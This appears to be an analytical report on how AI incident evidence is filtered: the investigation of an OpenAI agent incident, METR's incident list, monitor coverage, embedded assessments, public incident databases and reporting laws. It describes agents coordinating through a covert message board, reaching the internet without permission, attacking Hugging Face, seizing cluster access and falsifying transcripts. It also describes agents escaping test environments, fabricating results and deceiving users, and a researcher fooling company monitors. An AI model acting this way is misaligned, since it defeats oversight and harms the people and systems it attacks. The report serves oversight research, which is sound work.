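The investigators could check the passages that the model flagged much more easily than those it didn't flag. One search for agents that had considered alerting a human returned 10 hits, of which only three to six were real. Because of verification bias, those hits can't show how many real cases the model missed. The investigators know that it missed some falsified transcripts, including that of the agent that started the board, so their count of 96 is a minimum.

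The investigators also read some randomly chosen passages. But the transcripts were long and the agents wrote in their own shorthand, so grading enough passages to estimate how much the model missed would have taken a lot of the six days.

### Outside the dates and questions

The coverage tests apply only to the period that OpenAI defined, 26 June to 13 July, and in practice to its last week. OpenAI told the investigators that it started the period on the day a model first gained administrator access to the software store and ended it on the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. Almost every transcript the investigators read dates from 7 July or later. They saw only one from before 6 July, the day OpenAI switched to a fresh copy of the store and erased an earlier message board.

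OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a longer sequence of events. An agent left the first message for other agents on 12 May, and agents reached the internet without permission on 26 May. After the attack on Hugging Face, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network, and on 19 July they gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. The period from the first message to that day spanned 69 days, and the investigators had good coverage of seven of them.

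The number of messages is a poor measure of what the investigators missed. Only about 390 of the 70,677 classified messages on the copied board fall outside the investigators' period of 7 to 13 July. But that count leaves out the earlier board, which no longer existed, and the agents' most serious intrusion into OpenAI's systems came after 13 July.

The investigation also had a fixed list of seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. METR had proposed six similar questions before the investigation, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the nature of the test had contributed to the behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR had wanted such investigations to examine how an agent's motives arose from its training. The agreement left that out, along with whether the incident belonged to a wider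 pattern and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

The investigators also had no mandate to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, which excluded some important events within the agreed dates. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

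The investigators couldn't say how common the behaviour was among all the agents, even for the week they studied, because they had transcripts only from agents that had used the board or shown signs of the intrusion. OpenAI had launched "tens of thousands" of agents but didn't allow the investigators to publish the exact number. If it was 20,000, about 6% used the board, and if it was 90,000, about 1.3% did.

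The participation rate also depends on which of the board's agents are counted. About 58% of all agents that used the board joined the attack, but the rate was over 90% among the 533 that were already there at least four hours before the attack began. The lower figure includes agents that may have stopped running before the attack.

OpenAI could make comparisons that the investigators couldn't, because it had records of every task. It reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks before the incident. These made up 22% of all tasks but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Without the 22% figure, an outsider would know that most agents on the board had very hard tasks, but not whether other agents' tasks were just as hard.

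### The dispute over the terms

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, was among the critics of the terms, although his chief scientist had taken part. He told the Times that the investigation covered only a small part of what had happened, and arguably not the most important part. He thinks the compromise of OpenAI's infrastructure is better evidence of how severe the incident was and of whether the company is fixing the problem.

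OpenAI let the investigators read the logs only in its offices and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators had to paraphrase others. They say the report mentions any other removal that was important to their conclusions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, objected to the limits on access. She pointed out that outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also have intellectual property to protect.

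Wijk and colleagues disclose that METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. They say this affected judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stand by their conclusions. They took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000, and couldn't have analysed the transcripts in the time they had without it.

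The investigators also describe OpenAI as cooperative. Nine of its researchers answered their questions at some length, and the company invited them back twice when two days proved too short. After the coverage test showed that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, OpenAI provided a nearly complete set within about a week. The investigators call the exercise an excellent precedent.

An OpenAI spokesperson told the Times that the collaboration "sets an important precedent for the industry" and that the company would use what it had learned to better support future independent investigations. The company had also published its own technical report covering the full two months, which partly answers the complaint that the public heard about only one week. The Times, which is suing OpenAI over copyright, found that report less detailed than the investigators' account. But Shlegeris was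 asking for outside scrutiny of the other weeks, and the investigators had no authority to check the company's claims about them.

Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic congressman who supports mandatory reporting, told the Times that he believed the incident was unprecedented but couldn't be sure because companies report such incidents voluntarily. Fuller access to this one incident would not have resolved that uncertainty.

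## Incidents that AI companies share with outside assessors

Two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, METR published a list of 44 incidents from across the industry. The list was part of the evidence for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). METR examined whether AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could set up a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one, but couldn't have protected it well against a serious effort to shut it down.

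METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 incidents in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention, such as by breaking out of a restricted test environment or making up results. The incidents came from three sources, each with a different gatekeeper.

| Source | Incidents | Who chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | 24 | Companies decided what to publish, and METR took every incident with enough detail |
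| Private reports | 2 | Companies decided what to tell METR, which kept their names out |
| METR's own tests | 18 | METR picked the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions |

METR graded severity on two scales, overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four levels, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, then placed the incidents within each level, although seven of them came from Anthropic's published account of that model.

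The published severity totals combine all 44 incidents, so readers can't tell which source supplied the worst ones. The agent both overreached and deceived in 25 incidents, and in 5 it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review.

### What each source can show

METR's own tests are the only source with a known number of runs, so METR could calculate how often agents cheated on them. The 18 listed test incidents can't show that rate, because METR chose them in what it calls a "quick and ad-hoc review". Suppose there were exactly 100 cheating solutions, 10 of them involved elaborate deception, and METR listed all 10. Elaborate deception would appear in 56% of the listed test incidents but only 10% of the cheating solutions. METR also thinks agents probably made other attempts to cheat that failed.

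Even an exact rate from the tests might not apply to everyday work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, and test tasks are probably harder than most of what people ask agents to do.

METR believes that most of the public incidents happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 came from Anthropic's system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and the other 3 came from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta. Ranking the companies by this count would put Anthropic last for safety, when it may only have published the most detail. A company could have kept an incident off the list by describing it vaguely. If such rankings became common, companies would have a reason to be vague, much as a hospital has a reason to report less if a regulator treats every report as a failure.

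The same problem affects comparisons between models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6 supplied one incident, the card for Opus 4.7 seven, and the card for Claude Mythos Preview 13. The later models may have misbehaved more, but Anthropic may also have searched harder or written up more of what it found.

In November 2026, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general said the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The court has not tested that number, and it can't be compared directly with the 3 incidents OpenAI published, because the two counts cover different periods and probably use different definitions. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat a company's short list as evidence of good behaviour.

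The two private incidents show only that at least two incidents occurred beyond those made public. Readers can't tell whether both came from the same company or how many others the companies did not share.

METR also points out that no agent in the 44 incidents took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. This is partly a result of how incidents reached the list. If an agent had successfully hidden what it did, the company would have been less likely to notice and report it. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

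### Companies that could leave without notice

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and a wide range of non-public information. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of the non-public information could become public. Until a company had approved the release of any of this information, it could leave the project without METR telling anyone. A company could therefore apparently read METR's findings about itself before deciding whether to stay.

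Suppose five companies join an assessment like this, each with the same number of agent runs. Their agents cause 2, 3, 4, 5 and 36 serious incidents per million runs. The fifth company reads its private report and leaves. The public report can then truthfully state that the participants averaged 3.5 incidents and none had more than 5. The average for all five is 10, and the rate at the company that left is about seven times the highest rate in the report.

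The next report could mislead in the opposite direction. If the fifth company stays in that report and every agent behaves as before, the published average rises from 3.5 to 10, and incidents seem to have almost tripled. Readers could avoid that mistake by comparing only the four companies in both reports, but they would need separate figures for each company. METR named its four participants but tried not to invite comparisons between them.

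Disclosing that a fifth company had withdrawn would prevent much of the damage. Readers still wouldn't know that company's rate, but they would know the average excluded it and might suspect why. By design, readers of METR's report can't tell whether any company withdrew.

Companies that stayed could still redact or anonymise their information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it describes as a subjective judgement. Some "interesting pieces of color" that supported its main claims were removed without a note. Losing a few details matters little, but if companies mostly remove embarrassing ones, the published evidence will look milder than what METR saw.

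METR itself sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the risk assessment. It says its need for good relationships with companies also affected its decision to offer silent withdrawal and how hard it resisted redactions.

The terms were still better than those of some earlier projects, in which METR had to submit reports to companies for approval. This time the companies saw a draft one week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR stands by its conclusions but says it didn't design the pilot to provide "robust accountability". Allowing companies to withdraw silently may also have been necessary to get four competitors to take part. If so, a stricter rule could have left METR with fewer companies to report on, though the public might have learned which ones had refused.

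### Monitors as the first gate

Staff have to notice an incident before the company can decide whether to disclose it. AI agents produce far more text than staff can read, so companies use automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. Staff then check what the monitors flagged, and somebody more senior decides which confirmed incidents to disclose.

| Stage | Agent runs | Serious incidents among them |
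|---|---|---|
| All runs | 1,000,000 | 500 |
| Monitor flags the run | 2,000 | 300 |
| Staff confirm a serious incident | 60 | 60 |
| Company discloses it | 6 | 6 |

An outside assessor hears about 6 of the 500 incidents, or 1.2%. Incidents are lost at each gate for a different reason. The monitor may fail to flag unfamiliar behaviour, and busy staff may close an alert too soon. OpenAI's on-call staff, for instance, saw no need to stop the test after the June alert. The people at the last gate may withhold incidents because they worry about customers, lawsuits or competitors. Improving the monitor may not change that last decision.

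If the company is unusually open and hands over all 2,000 flagged runs, the assessor can see that 1,700 were false alarms or minor and that staff dismissed 240 serious incidents. But the assessor can't learn that the monitor missed another 200 serious incidents, because they aren't in the file. The monitor causes verification bias here, as the scan did in the earlier example.

METR found that companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. In early 2026, one of its researchers spent three weeks inside Anthropic trying to get past the company's monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort. The researcher's notes and brainstorming would have revealed the attempt almost immediately if the monitors had covered them, so METR thinks that current models would find it very hard to do the same. According to METR's *Updates*, employees of METR and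 Redwood Research later ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI and also found new weaknesses.

Tests in which a skilled person tries to fool a monitor can reveal specific faults that a company should fix, but they don't measure how many incidents the monitor misses in normal use. The tester will probably succeed more often than an agent that is just trying to finish a hard task. To estimate ordinary misses, someone has to review ordinary runs that the monitor passed.

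### Sampling the runs that nobody flagged

In the example, 200 of the 998,000 runs that the monitor didn't flag contain a serious incident. A random sample of 1,000 of these runs would contain no incidents about 82% of the time. If it contained none, the 95% upper confidence limit on the number of missed incidents would still be about 3,000, ten times the 300 that the monitor caught. A sample of 15,000 runs would contain three missed incidents on average, and would contain none about 5% of the time.

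Fifteen thousand transcripts are too many for a small team to read. An assessor could have a different AI model read them first and have people check some of its decisions, but that model would be another gatekeeper and would miss some incidents too.

If the monitor gives every run a suspicion score, the assessor can sample more heavily from runs just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 unflagged runs have fairly high scores and include 150 of the 200 missed incidents. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would contain seven or eight incidents on average, each representing 20 incidents among the 20,000 runs. The company would then know that its threshold was too high.

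The other 50 missed incidents are spread across 978,000 runs that the monitor scored as entirely normal. They could be the most important incidents, because an agent that hid its behaviour well would get a low score. The assessor therefore still needs to sample some of these runs.

All this assumes that the transcript is accurate, but some agents in the Hugging Face incident had falsified parts of theirs. In October 2026, METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and argued that companies should protect the tools that record agents' actions as carefully as other critical security systems.

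### METR's proposal for incident logs

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI said its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies keep systematic logs of such incidents and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead those investigations or at least review them closely.

The Decoder lists the access that METR thinks the researchers would need.

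- They could run the models involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.
- They would have complete transcripts, or the environments in which the incidents happened, and could interview staff.
- They could use AI classifiers to search the training data for similar incidents.
- For the most thorough investigations, they could test how a model behaves when part of its training data is removed.

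METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

A log would let an assessor check the later gates. If a company recorded all 300 incidents that its monitor caught in the example, an assessor could draw some at random and ask why staff dismissed them or the company didn't disclose them. The log would resemble the complaint files that American device makers must keep for inspectors.

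An incident log doesn't help with the first gate, because it can't include incidents that nobody noticed. Better monitoring would also raise the count. If a better monitor caught 450 of the 500 incidents, the log would grow by half even though the agents had behaved no worse. So the company also needs to record how many runs there were and how many the monitor examined.

The search of training data goes further because it covers records in which nobody had reported a problem. It could show whether an incident was the first of its kind or whether the model had done similar things hundreds of times during training. The researchers would still have to check some records that the classifier did not flag.

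Detailed investigations of the worst incidents are a good way to learn about causes, but they can't show how often agents misbehave. If the company alone decides which incidents are serious enough to share, it can keep an embarrassing case from outsiders by rating it less serious.

### The agreements of November 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published that month by the AI governance research institute GovAI, recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

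OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November. Four organisations took part in the assessments. Apollo Research, like METR, tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour, and Goodfire is a company that analyses models' internal workings.

| Assessor | Task | Who chooses the data |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI selects the models, training data and test results |
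| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within a run and access agreed with OpenAI |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | OpenAI selects the material and decides on requests for more |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Goodfire's announcement promises only "deep access" |

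Under the terms quoted in the newsletter thezvi, METR is to sample the model's attempts at tasks as well as the monitoring records. METR is to look for failures that OpenAI's existing tests and monitors may have missed. Its sample could include randomly chosen unflagged runs, which the earlier evidence lacks, provided METR draws the sample itself from a complete list. The work would cover only one training run, though, and OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a much broader survey. A second METR project, on monitoring, still depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on its scope.

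Transluce will have a limited choice of material. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work, starting in early December, with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and a large number of transcripts, and states that this isn't comparable to employee-level access. A longer assessment with broader access is due to follow in early 2027.

Goodfire's work is closer to ordinary technical help. It is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, but Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

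### People, redactions and refusals

OpenAI helps decide who assesses it and what they see. It must approve the Transluce staff who will work there, and can reject them over security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. Apollo Research's team of six, which will spend four months at OpenAI, can speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches the team, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak with other employees.

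Apollo Research can't publish something it learned only from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from rumours, but it also lets OpenAI veto publication of a problem that employees know about and nobody wrote down. Apollo may still report that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how the refusal limited Apollo's conclusions.

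All four assessors may publish findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Under Apollo Research's terms, OpenAI can ask to remove evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain the conditions and limits of its work as essential.

Transluce may report what access it requested, which requests OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. This is a clear improvement on the silent withdrawal that METR allowed in the spring. If Transluce asks for 20 sets of transcripts and OpenAI refuses 4, readers will know that a fifth of the requested sets are missing and can consider what they might have contained. Readers still won't know about records that Transluce had no reason to request.

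Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If that rule had applied to the Hugging Face investigation, the public report could have used only 122 of the 1,196 transcripts in OpenAI's final search, because an unreleased model had produced the rest. The rule keeps findings about the newest models from the public, even though Transluce will examine at least one of those models. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to that committee.

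### The dispute over access

OpenAI says it designed the rules to balance deep access with security, confidentiality and the independence of the assessments. According to the magazine Mother Jones, OpenAI can refuse Apollo Research's requests if they are technically infeasible, pose security risks or threaten intellectual property.

The security concern is reasonable. Anyone who stole an unreleased model or its training code could use it without OpenAI's safeguards, and every organisation with access is another possible target. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026, including the theft of a key for using public models, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But security is a better reason for OpenAI to make assessors work on site with company devices, as it does, than for it to choose which safety records they read there.

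Critics object mainly to the difference between these terms and Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks employees help outsiders find their blind spots. An assessor who sees only official documents could easily miss a problem that staff discuss every day.

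According to thezvi, OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during outside safety work. Whether or not the dismissals were justified, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an assessor. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack. He accused OpenAI of quietly abandoning its promise of "employee-like access".

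OpenAI answers that nobody has yet set standards for embedded assessments, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A year before the November agreements, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. The agreements give outsiders more of the information they need to provide that protection than the METR pilot required its participants to publish. They could be a good first step if the assessors report refusals openly and later agreements are broader.

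None of the four projects is meant to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules and commitments, as thezvi points out. An assessor could therefore find that a monitor works well without learning whether staff act on its alerts or whether managers disclose the results.

Anthropic's published arrangements with METR include reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In October and November 2026, METR reviewed two sections of the August report, on misalignment in high-stakes settings and on automated research. Reviewers can test the company's reasoning and challenge weak evidence. But Anthropic writes the reports, so an incident it leaves out may not come up unless METR learns about it another way.

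A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that AI companies shouldn't be the only ones to decide whether their models pass safety tests, just as drug companies don't have the final say on whether their trials are good enough. It supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would begin to create independent institutions for AI. An institution with legal powers could require companies to hand over unflagged runs and dismissed alerts, which assessors who rely on voluntary cooperation have to request.

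## Public AI incident databases and legal reporting thresholds

Anyone without access to an AI company's records has to rely on the failures that became public. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects news articles and other documents that volunteers submit. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor finds news reports automatically. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) found 1,460 incidents in the AIID and 9,218 in the OECD monitor, which also listed 5,312 "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

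The two totals differ partly because the databases collect and group articles differently. At the AIID, 123 named contributors supplied 84% of the 5,866 submissions, and most submit articles they happen to read. Human editors then group the articles into incidents. The OECD monitor takes clusters of related articles from a news service, and an AI model sorts them. The monitor processes only four days of news at a time, so a follow-up article a week later can become a second incident.

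### How an event enters a database

Mengesha and colleagues describe five filters that an event must pass before a database picks it up, followed by a check on whether it fits the database's definition. They consider a fatal self-driving car crash likely to get through, but not a credit-scoring model that penalises people from certain postcodes in a country where English isn't the main language. The table adds plausible details to both examples.

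| Filter | Fatal crash | Biased credit scores |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can see the harm | Police and paramedics attend | Each applicant sees only one refusal |
| Attribution: someone recognises an AI failure | The car had no driver | Applicants blame their own finances |
| Recording: a record exists and survives | The police and the car both have records | Nobody compares postcodes before the bank replaces the model |
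| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | A regulator investigates and journalists follow | No applicant can afford to sue, and no journalist hears of it |
| Capture: the database finds the report | English-language articles appear within hours | There is no article to find |
| Scope: the report fits the definition | A clear, single event | Harm with no obvious date or single victim |

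An incident's chance of reaching the database is the product of its chances of passing each gate. If the crash had a 95% chance of passing each of the six gates, it would have a 74% chance of reaching the database. If the credit scores had a 30% chance at each gate, they would have about a 1 in 1,400 chance.

### What the counts can't show

A rise in recorded incidents can mean that AI systems fail more often, that more people use them, or that people report failures more readily. Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for American users who talk to chatbots about suicide or self-harm. They compared the database entries with an estimate of how often a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

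| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the OECD monitor | 8 | 77 |
| Individual harms, without duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 |
| Estimated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% |

Database entries rose almost tenfold while the estimated share of conversations that were harmful fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to every chatbot. OpenAI measured its models' responses on especially challenging conversations, so the estimated share may well be too high in both years. Mengesha and colleagues put the probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell at only 59%. But even a large error would leave the true number of harmful conversations far above the handful of individual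 cases recorded. The databases therefore give a lower limit, like the lower of Manski's bounds, that is too low to be much use for measuring this harm.

The way incidents become public can also determine how severe they look. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 publicly disclosed events involving AI agents and other autonomous systems.

| How the event became public | Records | Somebody was actually harmed |
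|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Disclosure of a security weakness | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Overall, 38% of the records involve actual harm, compared with 24% (81 of 336) of those in which a generative AI system itself acted. A single security research site supplied 75 of those 336 records, none involving actual harm, which makes AI agents look less dangerous. Excluding that site would raise the share to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources would raise it to 40%.

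The same problem affects comparisons between types of agent. Among the 336 records, somebody was harmed in 8% of those about simple assistants and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant records are security disclosures or demonstrations, compared with 26 of the 59 for autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the whole registry so that each group had the same mix of disclosure routes, the shares were 42% and 45%. They conclude that the registry can't show how often agents fail, which vendor is riskiest or whether safeguards work, partly because people seldom report a safeguard that held.

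They recommend using the registry to find gaps in safety tests, which doesn't require a representative sample. One widely used set of 1,054 test cases, InjecAgent, consists entirely of attacks, so it can't reveal the kind of failure that occurred 92 times in the registry without an attacker. (The researchers' employer sells security products for AI agents, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.)

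### Media attention and better detection

An insurer needs a rate of AI incidents per unit of use, much like road deaths per mile driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate one from public data. Their incident index combines entries in the AI Incident Database (AIID), lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. The index roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, while usage more than quadrupled each year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by about 80% over the period.

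This improvement may reflect safer AI, but media attention also changed. When AI is in the news, journalists cover more of its failures, so recorded incidents rise with usage even if the true rate stays the same. Once failures become routine, fewer make the news. Trout and colleagues suspect under-reporting is the much stronger effect in the AIID. If the share of incidents reaching all their sources had fallen to a fifth over the period, that alone would explain the improvement.

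The ratio still falls when any one data source is left out, and it falls in 44 of the 45 combinations tested. A single source is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. These tests don't show how much the bias in each source changed over the three years.

Company figures have a different problem. A company that spends more on detection finds more violations, so its count can rise while the true number falls, as can happen with hospital incident reports.

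A change in policy can have an even larger effect. In 2024 OpenAI removed links to shared conversations in bulk after dropping a feature. These removals made up over 80% of the content actions it took on its own initiative that year. Trout and colleagues excluded them because including them would have made 2025 look like a dramatic improvement.

### Escalation rules applied to known incidents

Regulators can't investigate every incident, so they need criteria for choosing which ones to examine. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight such criteria from AI laws and from rules in fields such as public health and finance. They then applied the criteria to ten incidents, asking whether each would have been escalated, at which step and on what evidence, and varied the facts to see when the answer changed. Five incidents qualified for escalation,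 two qualified for a lesser alert, and three were discarded.

One discarded case was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets, which fell outside the scope. In the third, OpenAI's systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting, and the company allegedly didn't alert the authorities. The first criterion requires AI to have caused the harm, so it excludes cases like this one, where the alleged failure was the gatekeeper's decision not to pass on a warning.

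The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They worked less well for Grok, an AI chatbot whose users created sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. A reviewer who graded each image separately would have escalated none of them. The case qualified for escalation only because one criterion groups incidents that share a cause. Even then, Gomez and colleagues report that it didn't reach the "severe" level in any single category of harm, so the decision to escalate must have depended partly on their overall judgement of the case.

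The same team wrote the criteria and applied them to ten cases it had chosen, nine of which were already in the AIID. The exercise can therefore show kinds of incident that a rule misses, but not what share of all incidents it misses. It tested the team's own criteria, whereas the team based its criticisms of existing laws on comparing their wording with the results.

### Public incidents missing from company filings

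Companies listed in the United States have to disclose a risk in their filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) if a reasonable investor would care about it. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, used public AI incidents to test which risks companies disclose under this rule. They merged three databases into 9,001 incidents, identified the companies that had provided or used the AI, and collected 18,229 filings. AI models sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and people checked samples of the results.

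For 1,901 incidents, a company had filed both before and after the event.

| Did the filings disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44% |
| Only after | 99 | 5% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Never | 950 | 50% |

Filings disclosed the relevant risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. A fatal crash can cost a carmaker money, whereas disinformation mostly harms the public.

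The threshold also depends on the company's size. Amazon had a warning about the relevant type of risk in force for only 8 of 150 incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident may be too small to matter to investors in such a large company, although it would still matter to the people harmed.

Like reverse sampling, this method starts from cases that the gatekeeper didn't select and traces which of them reached the reviewer, here the investor, as the hospital studies did with patients' notes. But public incidents aren't a random sample of all incidents. A failure that a company kept entirely secret appears in neither the databases nor the filings, so the study can't estimate how many there are.

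The study also traced types of risk rather than individual events. When Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die, the incident counted as disclosed because its parent company, Alphabet, had already warned of that type of risk. The share of incidents that companies themselves reported, which is the closest equivalent to a hospital's reporting rate, is much lower, at 1.7% (33 of the 1,901). This doesn't show that companies broke the law, since they don't have to report an incident that wouldn't matter to investors.

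The main result holds up fairly well, since 26% of incidents would still have been missing if a warning about any harm from AI had counted as a match. But the study excludes companies without SEC filings, and OpenAI alone was linked to more incidents than any included company except Alphabet. The share of incidents never disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in early 2026. Much of this drop could come from companies adding broad warnings about AI, because only 1% of incidents led a company to revise its warning with specific details of the incident.

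### Who has to report, and when

The new AI laws are concerned with harm to people rather than to investors.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers and, in some cases, organisations using the system | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | December 2027 or August 2028, after a postponement |
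| EU AI Act and code of practice, most powerful general-purpose models | Providers; the deadlines come from the code, which companies choose to sign | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm; 5 for a serious security breach | August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | January 2027 |

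New York defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A company that develops one must warn an authority such as the police within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

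Under all these rules, the company first decides whether an incident is reportable, as device makers do with complaints. New York's 72-hour reporting period starts when the company determines that an incident occurred or learns facts that give it good reason to believe one did, so a company doesn't have to report an incident it never learns about.

The EU's threshold covers death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious damage to property or the environment. New York's threshold is much higher. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) quotes a definition of catastrophe that requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Theft of a model's weights (the files that store what it has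 learned) and loss of control over a model also count, but only if someone is killed or injured. California uses the same figures, according to Gomez and colleagues.

| Event | Why the authorities might not hear of it |
|---|---|
| A chatbot contributes to 60 suicides in a year | No single incident reaches the American threshold, and in Europe each death needs a link to the AI system |
| A cyberattack causes psychological harm to 10,000 people | It falls below both American figures, and the EU's "serious harm" to health is hard to measure |
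| Thieves copy a model's weights but haven't used them | New York requires a death or injury, though the EU code covers serious security breaches |
| A small lender's model penalises certain postcodes | The American laws cover only frontier models, and the EU's rule depends on someone noticing the pattern |
| Staff stop an agent just before it damages a power grid | No harm occurred |

California has one reporting trigger that doesn't require confirmed harm. It applies if a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls. Nobody is known to have been injured in the Hugging Face attack, so this trigger would have been the most likely reason for OpenAI to report it in California. OpenAI would have had to decide whether falsified transcripts and attempts to get past automated checks met that description.

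Even full compliance with reporting laws may add little to the public databases, because New York exempts the reports from its public records law, California doesn't require publication, and EU reports go to the authorities. Mengesha and colleagues found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026, although Illinois has since set a start date of early 2027 for such reporting.

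### Proposals for wider reporting

Requiring reports before anyone is hurt can reveal dangers earlier. Gomez and colleagues model their approach on the international health rules, which require a country to report even a single case of smallpox. Their short list of AI events to report includes help with making weapons of mass destruction, theft of model weights and loss of control. They would require such early reports only for events where there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the cause and the result. For example, a developer may know that its model explained how to make a weapon without knowing what the user did next. Keeping the list short also limits false alarms.

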